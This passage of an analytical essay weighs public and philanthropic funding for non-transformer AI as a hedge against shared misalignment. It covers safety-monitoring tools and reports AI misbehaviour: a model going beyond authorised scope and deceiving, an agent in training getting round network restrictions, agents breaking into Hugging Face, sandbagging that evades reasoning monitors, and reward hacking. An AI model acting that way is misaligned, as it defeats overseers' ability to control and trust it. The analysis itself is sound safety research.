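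The reasons for the competition are commercial and political. In *'We have no time to waste'*, Min's report for Euronews, SPRIND's Jano Costard said that Europe can't compete with "today's Anthropic and their products" and has to create abilities that current methods can't develop. He called the €125 million only a first step towards billions from investors. SPRIND doesn't mention safety or misalignment in either of its announcements. The competition might still produce a useful hedge, but only by luck or because a team cares about safety for its own reasons.

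### State support in the United States and China

DARPA's ANSR and CLARA programs are the clearest American examples of public funding for AI that departs from large neural networks. Their stated aims include robustness and assurance, so safety is more prominent in them than in SPRIND's competition, though it mostly means that the machines work reliably.

China's best-known AI companies build large transformers, but the state has also supported other approaches. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government backing, is led by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who returned from the United States. He doubts that larger language models will lead to general intelligence, and his institute works on agents that learn from little data and have explicit models of what they value.

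An alternative architecture developed in one country may not serve as a backup for another. If a flaw forced Europe to withdraw its transformer-based systems, a Chinese replacement would help only if China shared it and European governments trusted it. The same conditions would apply if China needed a European replacement. Open publication makes sharing easier, which is an advantage of UKRI's plan to release its laboratories' tools.

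### Philanthropic money

LawZero, the non-profit developing the Scientist AI, is the clearest case of philanthropists paying for a different training objective out of concern about misalignment. In August 2025 LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for safety benchmarks and algorithms, which brought its total funding to more than $35 million. Earlier donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. LawZero also presents its work as useful for scientific research and drug discovery, which may attract donors who aren't worried about rogue AI.

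Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, also funds research on the safety of existing kinds of model. The Astera Institute, founded by the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, funds work on AI inspired by the brain. A brain-like system could differ from a transformer in both architecture and learning method, but if it copied the brain's reward systems, it might acquire drives similar to people's. Byrnes raised much the same worry about LeCun's design.

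Projects with different funders may still rest on related ideas. ARIA named Yoshua Bengio, who leads LawZero's research, as scientific director of Safeguarded AI, and he and Dalrymple co-wrote the paper that set out guaranteed safe AI. Experts who work together can improve each other's designs, but they may also share a blind spot, so a donor who supported both Safeguarded AI and LawZero would get less diversity than it might appear.

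### The sums side by side

| Programme or company | Money | Main purpose | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | Tools for proving that AI-written software and other systems are correct | Central |
| SOFAIR and BOLD (UKRI) | Up to £60 million, with about £16 million at first | New architectures and learning methods, and less dependence on large suppliers | BOLD's director wants AI "better aligned with human needs" |
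| Next Frontier AI (SPRIND) | €125 million | Three leading European AI companies | Absent from both announcements |
| ANSR (DARPA) | About $47 million | Dependable military machines | Robustness and assurance |
| LawZero (donors) | More than $35 million by August 2025 | A predictor without aims of its own | Central |
| AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence (investors) | Billion-dollar rounds, according to SPRIND | Commercial AI built on other methods | Part of LeCun's case for world models |
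| Harmonic (investors) | $120 million in one round | AI that proves mathematics and checks software | Fewer errors |

The largest public sum in the table goes to the competition with the weakest stated link to misalignment. LawZero, which would change the training objective that many researchers blame for unwanted aims, had raised much less by August 2025. The comparison is rough because the sums cover different periods, but it shows that "funding for new paradigms" is a poor measure of how much governments and donors are hedging against shared failures.

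Private investors are spending far more on alternatives. A single billion-dollar funding round is more than 30 times the most that any SPRIND team can win. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, is developing world models. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, is trying to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience.

Mainstream companies spend far more. According to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, or about $33 million a day. At that rate, it would spend the Safeguarded AI budget in less than two and a half days. The five public and philanthropic programmes in the table total less than $400 million, which would cover less than a fortnight of Anthropic's expenses. Much of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers, so the gap in research money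 is smaller, though still enormous.

Governments can also spend money on AI risk in other ways. The British package that CNA describes totals around £600 million, ten times the most that SOFAIR and BOLD can receive. It includes an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £130 million for cyber defences. None of the items listed is specifically for a new kind of AI. A minister trying to reduce the danger from misaligned systems would have to compare a new kind of AI, which is an uncertain backup, with defences that might help within a year or two.

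### What public money can add

A grant adds diversity only if the work would not have happened without it. The billion-dollar rounds weaken the case for public support because they show that investors will pay for methods other than the transformer. But LeCun and Silver were already famous, and unknown researchers with equally good ideas may not find investors. Suppose four of SPRIND's ten teams would have raised enough money on their own. The competition would then have added at most six approaches, and fewer if some teams drifted towards mainstream methods.

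ARIA faces the same problem with verification. Soni reports in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* that investors have valued Harmonic at $1.45 billion and that its system can now check programs written in C, as well as chip designs. Metz describes similar efforts at several other start-ups and at Anthropic and OpenAI in *Cyber Defence*. If these companies succeed, they may produce many of the proofs ARIA wants without public money, just as frontier developers made its £18 million award look unnecessary.

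ARIA can still pay for things that companies have less reason to provide. A water company may not buy a verified firewall if an attack would mostly harm its customers and neighbours. A public red team can publish a failure that a seller would prefer to hide. ARIA's tools will be open-source by default, so customers won't have to rely on a company to check its own proofs. Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use the same tools to train their next models, so the programme could make mainstream AI more capable as well as easier to check.

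A government may add most to new paradigms by setting conditions that an investor would not. It could require a team to test its system on the same cases as a leading transformer and publish where both fail. It could also forbid training on other models' outputs, or pay to keep a working system available after commercial interest has faded. The announcements from UKRI and SPRIND contain no such conditions. ARIA's cancelled grant came closest, since it required a separate board and a public mission, but it did not require a model with a separate origin.

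Governments have to set such conditions early. Each of the three winners of SPRIND's competition can receive €26.5 million from it, and SPRIND plans to help each of them raise up to €1 billion. After that, the new investors will decide what the company builds, and SPRIND will own no shares that would let it object. The investors may prefer a hybrid with attention layers and the usual training data if it sells better.

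## Can a system that trails the frontier serve as a backup?

Funding for alternative AI systems is so small compared with mainstream companies' budgets that most of these systems will trail the frontier. How much this matters depends on a system's intended use. People could switch to an alternative system if frontier systems proved unsafe, use it as a guardrail that checks those systems' work, or keep it as a prototype to scale up later.

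### Three uses for a weaker system

A replacement has to do the work that people relied on the old system for, and a small difference in reliability matters a lot in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake about 61% of the time, compared with 22% for a system that gets each step right 97% of the time. An office could still use the weaker system for short tasks, or with more human checking, and could probably wait a few weeks for the switch. A hospital that had come to depend on AI might need the replacement within hours, so somebody would have to install and test it beforehand.

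A guardrail can be much weaker than the system it checks, but it has to separate harmful actions from harmless ones well enough that people leave it switched on. If it wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, a company whose AI takes 10,000 of them a day will have 100 unnecessary interruptions. The guardrail also has to be running before anything goes wrong. LawZero's Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals, could serve as a guardrail before it was capable enough to replace the systems it checked.

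A prototype can be even weaker if there is good evidence that it improves steadily with more computing power. After pre-training, developers would need time for post-training and safety tests, so a year from decision to release is a reasonable guess. If people needed the replacement for two years and it took one year to build, it could prevent only about half of the loss.

### What the option is worth

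Funding a backup is like buying an option, since the funder pays now for a choice that somebody may want later. Its expected value is

*V* = *f* · *d* · *u* · *L* − *C*.

Here *f* is the chance that the mainstream systems share a serious flaw and somebody finds it in time, *d* is the chance that the alternative lacks the flaw, and *u* is the chance that people can use the alternative when they need it. *L* is the loss the alternative would then prevent, and *C* is its cost.

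The earlier example gave the main paradigm a 20% chance of failing badly and a funding programme a one-in-ten chance of averting the harm. Those figures fit the formula if people would find the flaw in time half the time (so *f* is 10%), *d* is 50% and *u* is 40%. Their product is 2%, as in the earlier example. With an illustrative loss of £10 billion and a cost of £60 million, the expected benefit is £200 million and the option is worth £140 million.

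*L* is easy to overstate. People who discovered the flaw could switch off the faulty systems, and a backup would then prevent only the losses from doing without them. It would prevent more if governments would otherwise keep the faulty systems running because they had no replacement.

Doubling any of the three chances doubles the benefit, so the factor to worry about is the one that could be furthest from its assumed value. These ranges are also invented:

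| Factor | Low and high values | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|
| *f*, flaw exists and somebody finds it in time | 5% to 15% | £40 million to £240 million |
| *d*, alternative lacks the flaw | 25% to 75% | £40 million to £240 million |
| *u*, people can use the alternative | 2% to 80% | −£50 million to £340 million |

Usability has the largest effect on the result. The low figure is for a general replacement built on a small budget, and the high one is for a narrow system already in service. If the other factors stay the same, the option loses money when *u* is below 12%.

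However, the range for *d* assumes that the project has its own data and rewards. A new architecture with the usual training might have only a 5% chance of avoiding a flaw caused by the rewards. The expected benefit would then be at most £50 million, which is less than the cost, even if the system were certain to be usable.

A guardrail can block harm from a flaw that nobody has found yet, so *f* in the formula rises from 10% to the full 20%. However, it protects only against the actions it checks.

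### The gap at equal computing power

Some of the frontier's lead comes from spending rather than design. To separate the two, researchers train different architectures with the same amount of computing power. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) did this for transformers and xLSTM in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. xLSTM is a modern descendant of the long short-term memory network (LSTM) that uses a running state instead of attention. They trained 672 networks with up to 7 billion parameters on the same collection of web text, and xLSTM predicted text better than the transformers at every computing budget. They attribute this to the running state, which takes less computation than attention and so leaves more of the budget for a larger network.

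The result is encouraging but has limits. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and the transformers followed the 2023 Llama 2 design. The largest training run used 8.5 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the 10²⁵ above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk.

Small experiments have understated such gaps before. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that ordinary LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing power as modern transformers to reach an easy prediction target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Beck and colleagues' results show no reversal over a 30,000-fold range of budgets. Other attention-free designs also look competitive at this scale. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models of up to 7 billion parameters, all using substitutes for standard attention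 that need less computation, improved with scale much as transformers do.

A model can have a good average prediction score and still have weaknesses that would matter in a replacement. Earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that Mamba trails transformers at understanding long texts, learning from examples in a prompt and copying information from its input. Some of these gaps may be fixable. When Chen and colleagues let data bypass the step that blends neighbouring tokens, Mamba became much better at matching reversed sequences.

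No language model without attention seems to have come close to the leading models in published results on the hardest tests. The more striking results from unusual designs are on narrow tasks. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, reported that a network with only 7 million parameters, which repeatedly revises its answer, had solved 45% of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test. Several much larger language models of the time scored lower. But she had trained the network specifically for such puzzles, and it couldn't write a letter or a computer program.

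The evidence at equal computing power gives a funder some reason to keep an attention-free prototype, but it doesn't show that the prototype could replace a frontier system. Somebody would still have to pay for a frontier-scale training run to find out whether the advantage holds at that scale.

### If scaling stalls, and if it doesn't

The gap would be easier to close if mainstream AI stopped improving. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the survey had 475 participants, and the accompanying panel thought current systems lacked long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of events. The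 article also reports that 60% of respondents expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic. Alliancy reported in September 2026 that LeCun still considered language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

The survey predates the large gains of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, compared with 83.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, the reported score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. That comparison exaggerates the gain, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured only 62.7% with its standard software. The higher score depended on features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory.

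Even the lower figure is a large improvement. The sceptics could still be right about general intelligence, since a model can score very well on these tests without learning continually from experience. The respondents were also mostly academics (67%, with 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*), who may have seen less of what the companies were developing. But a funder who had counted on a stall in 2025 would have been wrong by September 2026. ARIA made the opposite judgement when it cancelled its £18 million award.

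Uncertainty about a stall also makes the option less valuable than the averages suggest. For example, progress might be equally likely to stall or continue. If it stalls, society depends less on frontier AI, the loss is £2 billion and the backup has a 70% chance of being usable. If it continues, the loss is £18 billion and the chance is 10%. The averages are still £10 billion and 40%, but the expected benefit drops from £200 million to £80 million because the backup is least likely to be usable when the loss is largest.

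### What OpenAI and its customers fell back on

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had also shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests.

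Customers missed an upgrade but could still use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI soon offered them GPT-6.1 Sol too. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost and came within 2.1 percentage points of it on a computer-use test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the shelving (*OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026)).

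The fallback models were not safer just because they were less capable. Digital Trends gives OpenAI's own results:

| Model | Failures in a computer-use safety test | Attempts to get round a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 17.4% |

Falling back on the previous generation could have been riskier than using the current one. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Moving to a newer model also carried risks. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model rated "high" risk for its ability to speed up the development of new AI.

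OpenAI's pauses affected its own research more than its customers. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). It paused again after an agent in training got round its network restrictions on 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* says that OpenAI planned to start a new run with extra alignment measures and tests. OpenAI did not intend to put the model involved back into training, so its long-term fallback was to try again with what appears to be much the same method.

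In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to a model they were already using. US export controls required the company to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. The controls lasted from 12 to 30 June. When Fable 5 returned, a new filter redirected some requests to the older Opus 4.8.

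Many users disliked the substitute. In IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, a group called BridgeMind says that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return because the filter sent too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those figures. Opus 4.8 also had some of the ability that had caused concern. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software vulnerabilities.

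Switching within minutes is harder still. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, failed for 68 minutes on 25 September. 凤凰网's *OpenAI黑色星期五！Codex全面宕机，硅谷码农提前“过节”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a developer who had four long tasks running and went to the gym when they froze. This is one anecdote, and waiting out such a short outage was probably easier than moving the work. But it suggests that the existence of a competing product isn't enough for work that can't wait.

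These were problems with particular models or services, so another model from the same company was usually an adequate substitute. None of the events showed what would happen if all models in the paradigm shared a flaw, and none of the accounts mentions customers switching to a different kind of AI.

### When a narrow system is enough

The best case against funding a weaker backup is that almost nobody would choose it. Customers who lost access to one transformer model would buy another, and PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Only a government order covering all transformer models would create demand for the alternative. Businesses would then push to end the order, especially if the backup did their work as badly as some users thought Opus 4.8 did.

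But if all the mainstream systems were off limits, people would compare the backup with having no AI at all, which is a much lower standard. The backup also wouldn't need to be able to solve research mathematics to dispatch ambulances or balance a power grid. Those jobs require reliability at a limited set of tasks. If such critical functions account for £6 billion of the £10 billion loss in the example, a narrow system with an 80% chance of being usable would have an expected benefit of £240 million, compared with £25 million for a general replacement with a 5% chance.

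That favours narrow backups, but it leaves out other ways to keep critical services running. If ordinary software and trained staff could prevent £5 billion of the £6 billion loss, the narrow AI system would add only £40 million in expected benefit, less than its £60 million cost. A funder should therefore look for functions that people can no longer perform without AI, or soon won't be able to.

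The operators of those services could learn how usable a backup is by running on it one day a month, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. This would keep staff in practice and reveal any hidden dependence on the mainstream system, such as a shared login service or a component that sends requests to the same company's model.

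## Safety knowledge that depends on transformers

People who switch to a backup architecture also need to know how to check that it is safe. Most recent AI safety research has studied transformers, and some of the results apply only to them. A funder who pays for a different architecture may therefore give up knowledge that helps people detect misalignment. How much knowledge is lost depends on what each safety method requires of the model.

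### What each method needs

Behavioural tests need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a tester can use the same task to check whether agents built on a transformer, a state-space model or a neurosymbolic system delete files against their instructions. But testers tend to look for weaknesses they already know about. A set of attacks developed on transformers would probably not include the passages that erase a Mamba model's memory. A model of any architecture could also pass by behaving well only when it detects a test.

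Preference training, which rewards the answers people prefer, also carries over fairly well to other architectures. The update depends on the reward and on the probability that the model gave to its answer. Transformers and state-space models calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens. A diffusion language model can fill in the same answer in many different orders, so developers have to estimate the probability, and a poor estimate makes training less reliable.

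Two other methods need more than inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers examine a network's internal activity to work out how it produces its answers, and many of their tools depend on the network being a transformer. Developers also monitor the reasoning that models write before they answer, which works only if the models reason in text. Either method might expose a model that behaves well only during tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers used models' internal activity to detect bad behaviour that the models had learned to hide from standard tests.

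### Tools that look inside a network

In both transformers and Mamba, each layer reads a list of numbers for the current token and adds its own result to the list:

*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ).

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In a transformer, *F* contains attention, and in Mamba it contains the state-space update. A tool that only reads or changes *h* doesn't depend on what happens inside *F*, so it should work on both architectures.

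In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested this on Mamba and on RWKV, another model with a running state. One of their tools was steering, in which they averaged *h* separately over examples of a behaviour and examples of its opposite, then added the difference to the residual stream while the model ran. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size. It had very little effect on flattery in either model.

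A more direct test of hidden knowledge used models that gave false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Paulo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads *h*, on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead, then used it to find the right answers to hard "Bob" questions. The probe's score is how often it ranks a true case above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. One standard probe averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. A related detector, meant to flag the "Bob" questions as abnormal, did slightly worse on Mamba (0.79) than on BTLM (0.84). These were small models made to answer falsely when they saw a particular name, which is a much easier case than a frontier model hiding something for its own purposes.

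Tools that look inside *F* need more rebuilding. Many studies of transformers trace how attention heads move information between tokens. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) recovers something similar from Mamba by treating the weight of each earlier token in the state as a form of attention. This method gives researchers about a thousand times as many attention maps to inspect as a transformer does.

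Work from 2026 shows a similar division. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used probes to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from the residual streams of Mamba and Pythia. The probes were about equally accurate on both models when limited to the same number of dimensions. But a probe on the residual stream could miss information that Mamba had stored in its running state and not yet used. For example, if a model read a secret instruction on page one and acted on it on page ten, the instruction might be hard to detect on the pages between.

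Nagaraj and colleagues could download a ready-made sparse autoencoder for Pythia, but they had to train their own for Mamba because they found no robust public one. That is manageable for a model with 130 million parameters. Barez and colleagues note that one of the more detailed tools can take thousands of GPU-hours to train for a model with 9 billion parameters, and developers of a new architecture may have to repeat that training.

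Barez and colleagues' survey reports that researchers have adapted steering, knowledge editing and some tests of circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour) to state-space models, "with varying success". Nobody yet has a standard way to trace cause and effect through a long series of state updates. Many studies measure what a model is about to do by its next token, such as "yes" or "no" in reply to a harmful request, but diffusion models fill in many positions at once, so they have no single next token to measure.

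Staying with mainstream models doesn't preserve the tools either. Many transformers now use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. Researchers often test a component by changing its activity and watching the output. In these models, the change can also alter which experts the later layers use, making it hard to separate the component's own effect from the effect of switching experts. A router that picks 8 experts out of 256 has about 400 trillion possible combinations in each layer. Hybrid models add another difficulty because only some of their layers use ordinary attention. A tool that traces ordinary attention heads would cover only about a quarter of Kimi K3's layers.

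The loss may also be smaller than you would expect from the amount of interpretability research. According to Barez and colleagues, AI agents that audit other models using tools that read internal activity haven't clearly done better than agents that only watch behaviour.

### Reasoning that people can read

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text gives developers an unusual opportunity to catch misbehaviour. An automated monitor can read it and flag signs of bad intent. Models have sometimes written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

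A model's written reasoning is most useful when the model needs it to complete the task. A transformer has to write down long reasoning because a later layer's result can reach an earlier layer only as a written token. Suppose a network has 100 layers, and each can do one step of a calculation. A task with 1,000 steps that must be done in order would take ten passes through the network, with intermediate results written down between them. Serious misbehaviour such as a long sabotage campaign probably needs that kind of planning. Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to, but this is less reliable because a model might learn to stop.

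Even reasoning that a model has to write out may not be readable. Models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human writing. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning on final results could weaken this tendency, and that rewarding reasoning for looking good could teach models to leave out what matters. They don't think developers should always preserve readable reasoning, since training the reasoning directly might improve alignment enough to justify making it less readable.

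A latent-reasoning model threatens readability more directly, because it feeds its internal activity back through the network instead of writing it down. If the 100-layer network could repeat its layers ten times before producing a token, it could complete all 1,000 steps without writing any text. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider this loss of readability before adopting such a design and record their decision in the document they publish with the model.

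The alternatives to transformers differ in how much they threaten readable reasoning. Mamba passes its state to the same layer at the next token, so later layers still can't feed earlier ones without text. The state's updates are also simple enough for software to combine many of them in a few steps, which suggests that the state adds memory more than long hidden reasoning. A masked diffusion model passes a draft made of tokens from one round to the next, though its early drafts are mostly gaps. LeCun's planner would compare possible futures as abstract representations, with no text to read. It looked like the most promising neural alternative for avoiding the mainstream's aims, but it would lose the most of the protection that readable reasoning provides.

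### How GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

The protection is also weakening among mainstream models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes measurements by Britain's AI Security Institute. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the mathematics problems rated at 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve about half of those rated at 3.6 minutes. Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training. When testers set rules for what the reasoning could contain, Astra followed them in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. OpenAI also told both models to deliberately do badly on a test and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning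 caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of Sol's.

In a more reassuring result, Astra could not secretly solve hard mathematics problems while writing software, because a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside innocent text. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI conceding that monitoring with full access had also become less effective at most output lengths.

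OpenAI found that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its reasoning. If both models misbehaved on 2% of tasks, and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's cases but only 45% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. The real effect is probably smaller, because OpenAI also monitors the models' actions.

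It isn't clear how much of the decline comes from Astra's architecture. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* that part of Astra is a looped transformer, in which a block of layers runs several times before the network writes a token. For example, a 60-layer network that ran a ten-layer block four times would have an effective depth of 90 layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of Korbak's paper, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

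The experts Kahn interviewed were more worried about the precedent. Studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so competitors have a strong reason to use more loops. If Pachocki is right, readable reasoning will fade as models improve, and a funder loses less by funding other architectures. If the critics are right, the choice of architecture still matters a great deal, and a funder could help by supporting only alternatives that still reason in text.

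### Whether language models are the safer path

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, argues that AI built around language models is safer than earlier kinds of agent. Language agents combine a language model with software that stores goals, plans and memories as ordinary text. A user can tell such an agent to reach the exit of a maze, whereas an agent trained with a designed reward might learn to go to green things instead. People can also read a language agent's plans. If the argument is right, funding a different paradigm could replace a fairly safe technology with a more dangerous one.

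Their argument was stronger in 2023, when language models learned mostly by predicting text. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, which brings back the problem of rewards that don't match what people want. A model can understand an instruction without adopting it as its goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face understood language very well but seemed to be trying to find out how the test worked. Astra's more private reasoning weakens the argument further, although language models still learn a great deal about ordinary human behaviour from text.

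Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's design, argues that some alternatives would be worse. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he predicts that the most dangerous AI will be a brain-like reinforcement learner, not a language model. A language model apologises because people do in similar situations, whereas a reinforcement learner would apologise only if doing so led to a reward, and would deceive people if that worked better. Byrnes thinks such a system would be ruthless by default and that nobody knows how to design a reward that would prevent this. Ineffable Intelligence plans to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience, which is close to what he fears. Even if such a system failed on different occasions from a language model, it could still be a poor hedge because it might fail much more often.

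However, if somebody is going to build brain-like AI anyway, safety researchers will need to understand it, and experience with language models may not help them much. This gives a funder a reason to pay for safety research on a paradigm without paying to make it more capable.

It also supports the main reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, that concentrating safety knowledge on one paradigm creates a single point of failure. If most safety researchers rely on readable reasoning and developers stop building models that produce it, much of the researchers' expertise loses its value at once. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, says in *Astra is hard to monitor* that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. The reply is a persuasive argument for research on alternative architectures,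 but it doesn't show that anyone needs to build one at frontier scale, because safety researchers can learn a lot from small models.

### Dividing a fixed number of researchers

Suppose a government can pay for 120 safety researchers and assign them to one, two or four paradigms. In this simplified example, a team of *n* researchers has an *n*/(*n* + 60) chance of making its paradigm safe enough to rely on, and the teams' outcomes are independent. Doubling a team therefore increases its chance of success by less than a factor of two.

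| | One paradigm | Two paradigms | Four paradigms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on each | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| Mainstream paradigm is safe | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| At least one paradigm is safe | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Every paradigm is safe | 67% | 25% | 1% |
| At least one is safe, if small teams achieve little | 80% | 75% | 59% |
| At least one is safe, if half the researchers build shared tools | 67% | 84% | 96% |

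Splitting the researchers between two paradigms raises the chance of having a safe paradigm to use from 67% to 75%. But it lowers the chance that the mainstream paradigm is safe from 67% to 50%, and people are already using mainstream systems. The split is worthwhile only if having no safe alternative would add more than twice the harm that the mainstream's failure causes by itself. If people used every paradigm and any failure could be disastrous, splitting the researchers would be much worse than concentrating them.

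In the row for small teams, the chance of success is *n*²/(*n*² + 60²), so a team achieves little until it reaches a critical mass. Concentrating effort then gives the best chance of having at least one safe paradigm. Interpretability may work this way, since researchers need to build tools and train models before they can answer any safety question.

In the last row, 60 researchers build tools that work on every paradigm, and the other 60 divide their time as before. With two paradigms, each benefits from the work of 90 researchers. The mainstream's chance of being safe is then 60%, and the split is worthwhile if having no alternative would add at least about 40% to the harm that the mainstream's failure causes. But shared tools can have shared blind spots. If there were a 10% chance that one made every paradigm unsafe, the chance of at least one safe paradigm would fall from 84% to about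 76%.

### Tools that work across architectures

Action monitors are a good investment because any kind of agent has to act to cause harm. They can catch an attempt to copy files or change permissions even when the agent's reasoning is hidden. Verified isolation like seL4's and proof checkers like Lean's kernel also don't depend on the kind of agent. Action monitors are weaker against a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test, because failing from lack of ability can look identical. They therefore can't replace tools that read a model's internal activity.

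Of those tools, probes and steering would take the least work to adapt. Researchers still lack a reliable way to read a model's running state, but Paulo and colleagues' work offers a start. They changed a recurrent model's behaviour by adding a vector to its state, for example making it write a story in French instead of English. Researchers could repeat the "Bob" experiment on larger state-space and hybrid models, using information that the model has to hold in its state for many pages. They could also plant the same hidden behaviour in a matched transformer, which would show how much detection ability is lost when the architecture changes.

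*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that an ordinary language model can score from a prompt. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. Both apply to any architecture that still reasons in text. But a model could score well on both by writing a clear and complete argument that had nothing to do with its decision.

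*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate latent reasoning into text. This could be valuable if latent reasoning spreads, but a fluent translation might be wrong. Before trusting a translator, researchers would need to test whether it can recover information they already know is hidden in a model.

Funders who want a hedge should spend less on detailed maps of one transformer's attention heads, though these may still be useful for mainstream safety. They could also require developers of new architectures to help adapt tools by releasing small models that outside researchers can examine. If SPRIND set aside 5% of its €125 million, safety researchers would have €6.25 million to study the new systems while they were still small.

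## How funding new architectures can speed up AI capabilities

A small open model that helps safety researchers examine a new architecture can also help a company decide whether to build a large model that uses it. Funding alternative architectures as a hedge may therefore speed up the race that made the hedge seem necessary. Competitors may copy a project's methods, use its tools to train their own models or hire its staff, or the project may itself become a competitor.

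### From a grant to the frontier

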